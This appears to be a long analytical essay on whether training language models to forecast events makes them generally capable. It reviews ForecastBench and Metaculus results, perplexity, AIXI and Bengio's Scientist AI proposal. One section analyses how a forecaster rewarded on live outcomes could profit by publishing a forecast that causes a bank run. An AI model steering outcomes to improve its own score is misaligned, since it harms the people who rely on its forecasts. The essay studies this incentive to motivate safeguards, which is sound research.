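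The tests also need to be large. Suppose two copies answer the same n questions, and on a share d of them one copy is right and the other wrong. If their overall accuracy is similar, the standard error of the difference between them is about

√(d/n)

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. If the copies differ on a fifth of them, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 3.2 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take about 2,000 questions. Repeating each training run with different random seeds would guard against chance differences between runs, since two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models.

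These experiments are feasible. Chandak and colleagues estimate that OpenForecaster's final training run took about 1,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and that the whole project took about 20,000. Training five copies three times each would take about 15,000 hours at the same scale. They have also released their models, data and code, so other researchers could begin by testing the existing forecaster on programming and planning.

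The most informative result would be the half-and-half copy beating the mathematics copy on unfamiliar tasks. Developers would not give up mathematics training for forecasting, so they need to know whether using some of that computation to train on events would be better. If the forecasting copy beat the original model but not the chat copy, its gain would be little evidence about forecasting in particular. If it did no better than the copy trained on shuffled outcomes, it would have learned nothing from the events themselves that carried over to other tasks.

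## How prediction scores relate to other benchmarks

No one has yet run such an experiment, so most of the evidence on prediction and general ability comes from comparing existing models. These comparisons can test only the weakest version of the claim, that a prediction score indicates general ability.

### Text loss as a measure of ability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare their models by how well they predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most other AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. His measure, perplexity, is another way of expressing log loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

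OpenAI tested its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Later models scored below 0.80 and improved sharply in mathematics and cybersecurity. At about 0.76, they began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

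If loss is measured in natural logarithms per token, as is usual, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means the model's typical probability for the correct next token rose from 40% to 47%. This small gain in prediction accompanied a very large gain in ability, as one would expect if the last reductions in loss are the ones that depend on reasoning. But the comparison covers a few models from one company, and the newer ones also differed in post-training, which may account for much of the gain in ability.

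Comparing models from different companies is harder, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 1,250 tokens with an average loss of 0.64. Both have a total loss of 800, so they predict the file equally well, but the second appears much better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this problem, but not the other one that Hindustan Times mentions, which is that companies train on different mixtures of data. A model trained on more code will have an advantage on a test made of code.

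In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures of progress. A common objection is that models can improve a great deal after pre-training without any change in perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. He measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models with the same text loss, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result was similar for loss on code, web text and other data.

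So if the best open models gained 10 points a year, models that were no better at predicting text would still gain about 5. Those 5 points probably come mainly from post-training, much of which rewards correct answers rather than accurate prediction. Text loss remains a fairly good indicator, but better text prediction explains only part of recent progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure also applies to the leading closed models.

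### The general factor in benchmark scores

Psychologists noticed more than a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They attributed this to a general factor, a single underlying dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among the scores. AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks by ranking the models on each and measuring how well the rankings agreed. The usual formula for this rank correlation, when there are no ties, is

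ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73 overall, 0.79 within the same category (such as two mathematics tests), and 0.68 across categories. (In describing its method, Epoch swaps the last two figures and counts 15 benchmarks, but only the order given here fits its conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.) A model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too, although nothing about the tests guarantees this.

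The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates this shared ability. It jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, which places models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. Individual benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. The correlations are partly due to each benchmark being an input to the index, but this effect is small with so many inputs. In a plain average of 17 unrelated tests, each test would have a correlation of only about 0.24 with the average.

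Time is a more serious problem. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so any two benchmarks that cover several years of models will agree to some extent. Suppose two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.85 with release date and nothing else in common. They will have a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 with each other, almost exactly Epoch's median. A researcher can remove the effect of time with

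r = (r₁₂ − r₁ₜ × r₂ₜ) / √((1 − r₁ₜ²)(1 − r₂ₜ²))

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the benchmarks, and r₁ₜ and r₂ₜ are their correlations with release date. If r₁₂ is 0.73 and the other two are 0.85, only 0.03 remains. If the other two are 0.7, 0.47 remains, which would still be a substantial general factor. (The correlations with release date are invented.)

Epoch AI acknowledges this. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. The comparisons also involve few models, in some cases only five. With five models, two unrelated rankings have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The agreement across so many benchmarks is unlikely to be pure chance, but it reflects AI's improvement over the years more than differences between models of the same age.

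### How ForecastBench compares forecasters

Testing whether event forecasting follows the same pattern requires reliable forecasting scores for many models. The main source is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. It runs every two weeks with 500 questions about events that have not yet happened. Bastani and colleagues describe two kinds of questions.

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which software generates from databases. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its average over the previous year. The other half are market questions, from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

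Forecasters answer different questions at different times, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.15 on hard questions where the market scored 0.17, and another scores 0.05 on easy questions where the market scored 0.03. Subtracting the market's score gives the first an adjusted score of −0.02 and the second +0.02. Lower scores are better, so the first is the better forecaster, even though their raw score is three times as high.

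Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did on them. This makes it possible to compare forecasters who never answered the same question. If superforecasters beat an older AI model by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and a new AI model beats that older one by 0.01 on questions from 2025, the statistical model estimates that the superforecasters are 0.02 better than the new AI model.

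That works only if the older model is equally good in both years. But its knowledge goes out of date, so it may do worse on the later questions and make the new model look better than it is. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data and code, reports that the institute limits this bias by no longer using a model to estimate difficulty once its training data is more than a year old.

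ForecastBench has had two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard measures models without any aids. On the tournament leaderboard, developers may add search tools, train models further, or combine several models, and the models can also see the market price. A third, preliminary leaderboard gives early results on dataset questions alone.

### From a clear human lead to parity

When the institute introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench* (2024), expert forecasters beat the best language model on a random sample of 200 questions, and the difference was statistically significant.

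The models then improved steadily. GPT-4, from March 2023, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101, while superforecasters scored 0.081. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the models' scores were improving by 0.016 a year and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The general public's median forecast had fallen in a year from second place, behind only the superforecasters, to 22nd.

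The improvement of 0.030 in two years, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, closed three fifths of the gap between GPT-4 and superforecasters. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, GPT-4 scored 48, GPT-4.5 scored 60 and superforecasters scored 68. No forecaster can reach 100 because some uncertainty is irreducible.

In early 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported a remaining gap of 0.017 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and again projected parity for November. Two systems tied for second place. For one, xAI simply gave a preview of Grok 4.20 its usual search tools and averaged eight forecasts. The other, from a company called Cassi, was a pipeline that searches for evidence and combines forecasts from several models.

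In July, about four months earlier than projected, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's had also overtaken them on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement because many concern one-off events. Superforecasters had expected this to take longer. In a survey the institute published in February, their median prediction was that AI would beat the benchmark's superforecaster score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

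"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal", because a small sample can hide a real difference. On market questions, Dominus puts the superforecasters 0.0173 ahead of the market price (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354) and Cassi 0.0220 ahead (0.0055 to 0.0403). Based on those intervals, the difference between the two would need to be about 0.024 to be statistically significant, which is more than the gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in October 2025. The data are consistent with parity, but also with a modest lead for either side.

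The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters made them on a single day in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the drop is a fair objection to announcing parity from preliminary scores.

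Another objection is that the models may be better than they look. As a reader of their post noted, Bastani and colleagues compared a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. The median of a group is usually more accurate than most of its members, because individual errors partly cancel out. A fairer test would compare one model with one person, or a group of models with a group of people.

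### Copying the market

Market questions on the tournament leaderboard come with the market's own forecast. Copying it is a sensible way to get a good score, but requires almost no knowledge of the events. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. The forecasts matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median deviation was half a percentage point. This made GPT-4.5 the best language model on market questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer ones.

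Dominus calculated how much the price is worth. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, which converts a Brier score B into

(1 − √B) × 100

so that always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. These are the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
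| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The price itself, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Having the price improved the typical run by about 16 points, but the models still did worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged. Of 527 forecasters and systems with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to being significantly better. Both look significantly better if each is tested alone, and testing them that way is reasonable because other people had already singled them out.

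Superforecasters could also see the market price, and some mentioned it in their explanations. A high score on these questions therefore shows that a forecaster can improve on the market, and most of the variation among the weaker systems reflects how well they use a price set by others.

The index also drifts because the institute converts an adjusted score by adding back the average difficulty of all market questions, which rose by about 37% between April and August. As a result, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Plotting the published scores over time therefore shows a false decline. The adjusted scores don't have this problem, and they still show that the best AI systems improved. In April the best system was slightly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and by August Cassi was clearly better than it.

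It is still unclear whether the leading systems forecast independently of markets. Cassi's pipeline compares its forecast with the market price and reviews the forecast if the two differ widely. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. The system's explanation of one forecast reported heavy reliance on market information.

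The baseline leaderboard gives better evidence that the models themselves have improved, because they aren't given market prices to copy. In October 2025, scores on its market questions were improving by 0.036 a year, more than twice the rate on the tournament leaderboard. The median of 51.5 in the table is low partly because it includes models of all ages, but it also shows that most models can do little on these questions without news or a market price.

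### Results from Metaculus

Metaculus runs a separate series of live comparisons. Its hand-picked professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as AI systems built by outside developers, and Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best systems. For a yes/no question, the score is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the AI team gave to the actual outcome and h is the probability that the professionals gave. A score of −20 means that the AI team gave the outcome about 18% less probability, so 57% where the professionals gave 70%.

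Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, report these scores:

| Season | AI team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

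(The last interval is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.)

Through the middle of 2025, this series showed no apparent improvement in AI forecasting, while ForecastBench showed steady progress. The intervals for the first four seasons are wide enough to hide substantial improvement, and the questions and competing systems changed from season to season. But the later change is too large to be noise, since the interval for spring 2026 doesn't overlap with the one for April to June 2025.

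People were still ahead in some respects in the summer. When Wilson ranked the professionals and the AI systems individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. The comparison also depends on which AI systems are included. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so the typical system was still well behind.

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition open to the public, for the first time on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Entrants predicted things such as the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars,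 and it beat entries from four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The cup is a weaker test than the team comparison because its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Its scoring also favours forecasters who stay closest to the correct answer for longest, which helps an AI system that can check the news constantly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes such tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

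Its account of how these systems forecast matters more for whether prediction scores indicate general reasoning. The author used to think that forecasting depended mainly on judgement, and now thinks that people often use judgement because they lack time for the analysis. An AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDF files published by Ethiopia's election board. If much of the advantage comes from this kind of thoroughness, a top score is good evidence that a system can find and combine information, but weaker evidence of the kind of reasoning that a hard mathematics problem requires.

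### Whether forecasting belongs to the general factor

Forecasting scores probably follow general ability, because the leading forecasting systems mostly use the same commercial models that do best at programming and mathematics, and have improved as those models improved. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind systems built for forecasting.

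But release date could explain this too. The institute's posts give adjusted scores for four well-known models, which happen to make a good illustration:

| Model | Date | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.117 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.101 |
| Grok 4.20 (preview) | October 2025 | 0.102 |

The four models' release dates and scores have a rank correlation of 0.8. Almost any benchmark on which scores improved over those two and a half years would therefore rank these models in nearly the same order and appear to agree with ForecastBench. Four models are also far too few to support a conclusion, and the institute picked them to show progress. GPT-4.5's rank is partly due to copying, and Grok had search tools.

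A convincing comparison would correlate the ForecastBench and Epoch Capabilities Index scores of models that are about the same age and have no access to tools or market prices. With ten models, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The comparison should exclude ForecastBench from the index's inputs, so that the benchmark isn't partly compared with itself.

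The age of a model matters more in forecasting than in mathematics because forecasts depend on current facts. A model whose training data ends in 2024, for example, may not know who is president. Newer models could therefore forecast better because their knowledge is fresher, even if they reason no better. This advantage is probably larger on the baseline leaderboard, where models can't look up the news. The tournament leaderboard reduces it, but scores there also reflect the tools and the market price. Many of the leading tournament entries also combine several models from different companies, so they can't be matched to a single model's results on other benchmarks.

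When researchers compare only models of the same age, the scores are close together, so luck accounts for more of the difference between them. If half the variation in forecasting scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.9 with general ability will appear as about 0.64 (0.9 × √0.5). A low correlation among current models would therefore not show that forecasting is a separate skill. Researchers could reduce the problem by having every model answer the same large set of questions.

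Forecasting may not be a single skill. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the idea. Experts who spoke to the blog thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions but expected it to improve gradually. Because conditional questions are closer to a test of causal understanding, ordinary forecasting scores may overstate how much general reasoning a model applies to events.

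Human forecasters also differ greatly in skill. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Superforecasters are chosen for this one skill, but like other people they can also learn a new job or hold a conversation. A model that matches their forecasts may not be able to do those things.

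### From indicator to cause

Even a perfect correlation between forecasting and other abilities wouldn't show that training a model to forecast improves its other abilities. The correlation could arise because forecasting skill helps with other tasks, because skill at other tasks helps with forecasting, or because better pre-training and more computing power improve everything at once. The last explanation is the most plausible for most models on these leaderboards, since their developers apparently never trained them to forecast.

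Vocabulary tests show the difference between an indicator and a cause. People with large vocabularies tend to do well on other mental tests, so a vocabulary test is a reasonable quick measure of general ability. Somebody who memorises a list of 5,000 rare words will score much higher but won't become correspondingly better at geometry. The test was informative because people usually learn words by reading and understanding a great deal, which memorising the list skips.

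Forecasting scores could lose their value as an indicator in the same way. Lightning Rod (2026) reports that its specialised model Foresight-v3, which runs on a single graphics processor, ranked fourth on ForecastBench on 6 July 2026. It scored 67.7 overall, compared with 69.3 for superforecasters. If Foresight-v3 is about as good at programming and mathematics as other models with similar forecasting scores, its training may have improved its general ability. If it is only as good at these tasks as other models of its size, developers can raise forecasting scores without improving general ability, and the scores will become a worse guide to that ability as more developers train for them.

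## Would an excellent forecaster be a general intelligence?

If forecasting training worked as well as its supporters hope, it would produce a system that reasons well about every subject and gives better probabilities than any person or market. That system would still only answer questions. An agent also has to choose what to do, and AIXI, a theoretical agent, shows most clearly what choosing actions adds to prediction.

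### What AIXI adds to prediction

*Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, combines two older theories to form AIXI. Decision theory specifies how an agent should act in an environment it already knows. Solomonoff's ideal predictor can learn an unknown environment, but only by watching it.

At each step AIXI takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, a number that measures how well it is doing. At step k it chooses the action

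aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

where m is the last step, and the final sum runs over every program q that, when given the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The formula has three parts:

| Part | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Σ(q) 2^(−length of q) | Prediction: how much weight to give each possible future, for each series of actions |
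| [rₖ + … + rₘ] | The goal: the total reward in that future |
| The alternating max and Σ | Search: the best action at each step, averaged over what might come back |

The search produces behaviour that prediction alone doesn't. Suppose a firm thinks a new product has an even chance of earning 100 or losing 80. Launching it now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10 on average. If the firm first runs a trial that costs 5, it can learn which outcome to expect and drop a bad product. That plan is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 45 on average. The prediction about the product is the same in both plans, and the firm finds the better plan, which is to learn more before acting, by searching over possible actions.

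*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but says its major drawback is that no computer can run it. Programmers have built rough approximations of AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that one approximation learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

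AIXI, a theoretical agent built around an ideal predictor, can support either side of the argument about forecasters. Given the predictor, the rest of the agent takes only half a line of mathematics to define, which suggests that prediction is the hard part. But with 10 possible actions and 10 possible responses at each step, carrying out that half line means weighing 10²⁰ sequences to look ten steps ahead. AIXI's rewards also come from outside the agent, so someone else has to choose its goals.

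### The case that little is missing

A real forecaster could do AIXI's job in a simpler way. A person or a program lists the options, asks the forecaster what would follow from each, and picks the option a with the highest value of

Σ P(y | a) × u(y)

where the sum runs over the possible results y, and u(y) says how good each one is. A firm that is thinking of cutting its prices would ask for the probable profit at several prices and choose the best. After acting, it would ask again.

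Some supporters of forecasting training argue that a strongly superhuman forecaster would be enough to solve most of humanity's problems, even if it only returned probabilities. People and organisations would make far better decisions because they would know the likely results of each choice. Progress might be slower than with an AI agent that acted on its own, but it would be fast enough.

They also think it would be safer. People would keep the power to act, the developers could cut the forecaster off from the internet, and its training would reward it on a simple, objective measure, which is how well its predictions matched what happened. Such training might also improve advice. Today's chatbots learn to give answers that experts currently agree on or that the user likes, but a forecaster could predict which advice the user would much later be glad to have followed.

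The claim about problems seems too strong, because many problems persist even though people know roughly what would help. A forecast that a tax would reduce pollution doesn't get the tax through parliament. The forecaster could also estimate which campaign for the tax would succeed, but that wouldn't resolve voters' disagreements about what they want. The claim about safety holds only while people choose which actions to take. A short program could query the forecaster, select the action with the best predicted outcome and carry it out automatically, and a company in a hurry would have good reason to write one.

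### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a predictor that is useful without being an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, to help researchers and act as a guardrail on AI agents. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop it, regards agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI is meant to have a great deal of intelligence, but as few goals and as little ability to act as possible.

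The latest result is a formal safety argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that estimates the probability that one statement is true, given others. Two features of its training are supposed to keep it honest.

If a web page contains the claim that a drug cures flu, the training data records only that the claim appears there. Whether the drug works is a separate statement, which the Predictor has to assess using all the evidence. It is meant to explain what people write without learning to imitate them, since imitation could also teach it their goals and deceptions.

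The other feature is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. It learns from a fixed dataset, and what happens after someone uses a prediction doesn't feed back into the same training run. Most of the event forecasters described earlier meet this condition, because they trained on events whose outcomes were settled before they made their forecasts. A system that trains on live events, as FutureWorld does, meets it only if nobody acts on its forecasts before the events happen.

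Ordinary software around the Predictor supplies any agency the system needs. Before the software releases an answer or takes an action, it uses the Predictor to estimate how likely doing so is to cause harm, and does not proceed if the added risk is above a threshold.

Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm too often even with the guardrail in place:

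probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. With invented figures of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, which random errors would almost never produce. C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harm or anything that leads to it.

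The conclusion depends on those two arguments because Bengio and colleagues give reasons for thinking the factors are small but don't measure them. They also describe what converting text into claims must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. The bound doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, misuse by people, or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The last exclusion matters most here, because a Predictor would need an agent built on top of it to meet any definition of AGI that requires acting.

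No working product has tested the argument yet. In September 2026, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that the two governments would provide C$300 million for the next phase of development. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

### Correct forecasts and wrong advice

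Choosing the option with the best forecast can go wrong even if every forecast is correct. Suppose hiring a consultant cuts a firm's risk of failure from 50% to 45% if the firm is struggling, and from 10% to 5% if it is healthy. Struggling firms are much more likely to hire one. They make up 80% of the firms that hire and 20% of those that don't. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Struggling firms | Healthy firms | All firms that made this choice |
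|---|---|---|---|
| Hired a consultant | 45% | 5% | 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 5% = 37% |
| Didn't hire one | 50% | 10% | 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% |

If a forecaster knows only whether a firm hired a consultant, the correct forecasts of the firm's risk are 37% if it did and 18% if it didn't. A manager who compares these forecasts will decide against hiring, which will raise the firm's risk by 5 percentage points whatever state the firm is in.

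The forecasts answer a question about observation: how often do firms that hire consultants fail? The manager needs the answer to a question about intervention: how would hiring one change this firm's risk? Researchers who study causes write the second kind of probability with the word "do":

P(failure | hire) = Σ P(failure | hire, state) × P(state | hire)

P(failure | do(hire)) = Σ P(failure | hire, state) × P(state)

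Both sums run over the two states, struggling and healthy. They differ only in the last term, because making a firm hire a consultant doesn't make it more likely to have been struggling. If half of all firms hire, then half are struggling, and the risks under intervention are 25% with a consultant and 30% without. A manager who knows nothing else about the firm should use these numbers. But forecasting training would penalise a model for giving them, because each is 12 percentage points away from the observed rate among firms that made that choice, which adds 0.0144 to the average Brier score.

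One reply is that a good forecaster would look at the firm's accounts. Once it knows the firm is struggling, it forecasts 45% with a consultant and 50% without, and the advice is right. This works when the evidence includes everything that influenced the decision, but fails if the owner hired the consultant because of a private worry that no document mentions.

Another reply is to ask instead how likely the firm would be to fail if a coin toss decided whether it hired. The correct answers are then 25% and 30%, and a forecaster that understands why firms fail could work them out. But firms almost never decide this way, so there would be few outcomes to train on, and models have so far been weaker on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

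Bengio and colleagues build interventions into their framework so that the Predictor can estimate what would follow if somebody took an action or released a forecast, but this does not ensure that the estimates would be right. They assume that factual explanations will prevail over imitation of what people say, because a single causal account can explain evidence from many sources. They say this assumption needs testing.

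AIXI doesn't have this problem with its own actions. Its programs receive each action as an input, so an action is never evidence about the state of the world. AIXI can also try things and see what happens, which a forecaster trained on news reports can't do.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the event it is about. Suppose depositors trust a forecaster's published estimate of the risk that their bank will fail. If the estimate is 30% or lower, they stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it is higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%.

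If p is the published forecast and f(p) is the chance of failure after people have read it, the forecast is accurate when p = f(p). For the bank, both 5% and 99% are accurate. An accurate forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for 5% and 0.0099 for 99%. A forecaster rewarded for low scores on live events would therefore do best by publishing 99% and causing the bank to fail. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the forecast can't influence the outcome.

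In other cases no forecast is accurate. Suppose an epidemic has a 70% probability, but people take precautions that reduce it to 10% if the published forecast is above 50%. The closest forecast is then 50%, which is 20 percentage points too low.

The Scientist AI design handles this outside the Predictor. The Predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and the surrounding software uses explicit rules that people can inspect to choose among the forecasts that would prove accurate once announced. If none would, it can choose one that comes close. Because training never rewards the Predictor for outcomes it has caused, the Predictor shouldn't learn to prefer bank failures.

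This seems a sensible solution, but it requires a criterion besides accuracy for choosing what to publish. Choosing 5% over 99% means deciding that the bank should survive, and somebody has to supply that preference. The problem is minor for today's forecasters, which few people follow, but it would be much larger for a superhuman one that every bank, government and voter consulted.

### Finding options worth asking about

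The manager had two options, but most plans have many steps. With 20 choices at each of ten steps, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible plans. A forecaster that assessed a thousand plans per second would need more than 300 years to assess them all.

A long search also favors plans that the forecaster overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a 50% chance of success, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The plan with the highest forecast will then appear to have about a 66% chance, even though it is no better than the rest, because its forecast has the largest upward error.

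The obvious way to shorten the search is to plan one step at a time. For each of the 20 possible first steps, the program gets a forecast of how likely the plan is to succeed if someone chooses the remaining steps well. It picks the best step and repeats this for each later one, so it needs only 200 forecasts. But the forecaster can't make these forecasts accurately without some idea of what the good later steps are, so it must be able to do much of the planning that the program did before.

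An ideal forecaster could be used to invent options as well as evaluate them. Normally someone has to think of an option before a forecaster can evaluate it, so a forecaster that can predict whether a drug will work is of little use for a disease for which nobody has proposed one. But suppose an engineer wants the shortest program that passes a certain set of tests, and it is 1,000 bits long. Instead of testing all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, the engineer could get the program by asking a perfect forecaster 1,000 yes/no questions, one about each bit.

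A real forecaster would probably answer about 50% to all 1,000 questions unless it could already write the program. Perfect prediction therefore requires the ability to invent, but an excellent forecaster of elections and court rulings might still lack that ability, because its training would have given it hardly any practice at inventing.

LawZero's design uses a generator to propose ideas and a neutral estimator to judge them. Developers of a forecasting agent could similarly have it judge proposals from an ordinary language model. That would probably work better than asking about bits, but forecasting would then supply only the system's judgement, while its inventiveness would come from the language model's training.

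### Using predictions to choose AI experiments

AI research offers a good test of whether judgement of this kind helps anyone to act, because experiments are easy to propose but can be very expensive to run. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that Lee and colleagues cite. Training on past results raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the better of two research ideas from about chance to 77%. The model also had software that searched older papers.

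Some of that gain may come from more consistent answers. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the model picked a different idea the second time. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% after the same training, so the training data alone was not enough to produce that gain.

On 45 pairs about language models, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for groups of five expert researchers deciding by majority vote. The difference is only seven pairs, too few to show how far ahead the system is. The system also chose correctly 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have seen in training.

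When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers, its accuracy was only 48%. They suspect that its reasoning on this task was too poor to learn from. The successful version learned directly from the results, so it may have picked up a researcher's intuition for what works without getting better at explaining why.

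*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results can match or beat the leading general-purpose models at predicting which research ideas will succeed. But the paper doesn't measure how much such a model would help researchers choose what to try.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 could predict the improvement from a proposed change to how AI models are trained or run. The test drew on 2,653 records of such experiments, which had taken about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. When Claude could read records of earlier experiments on the same system, the rank correlation between its predictions and the real results rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other systems raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

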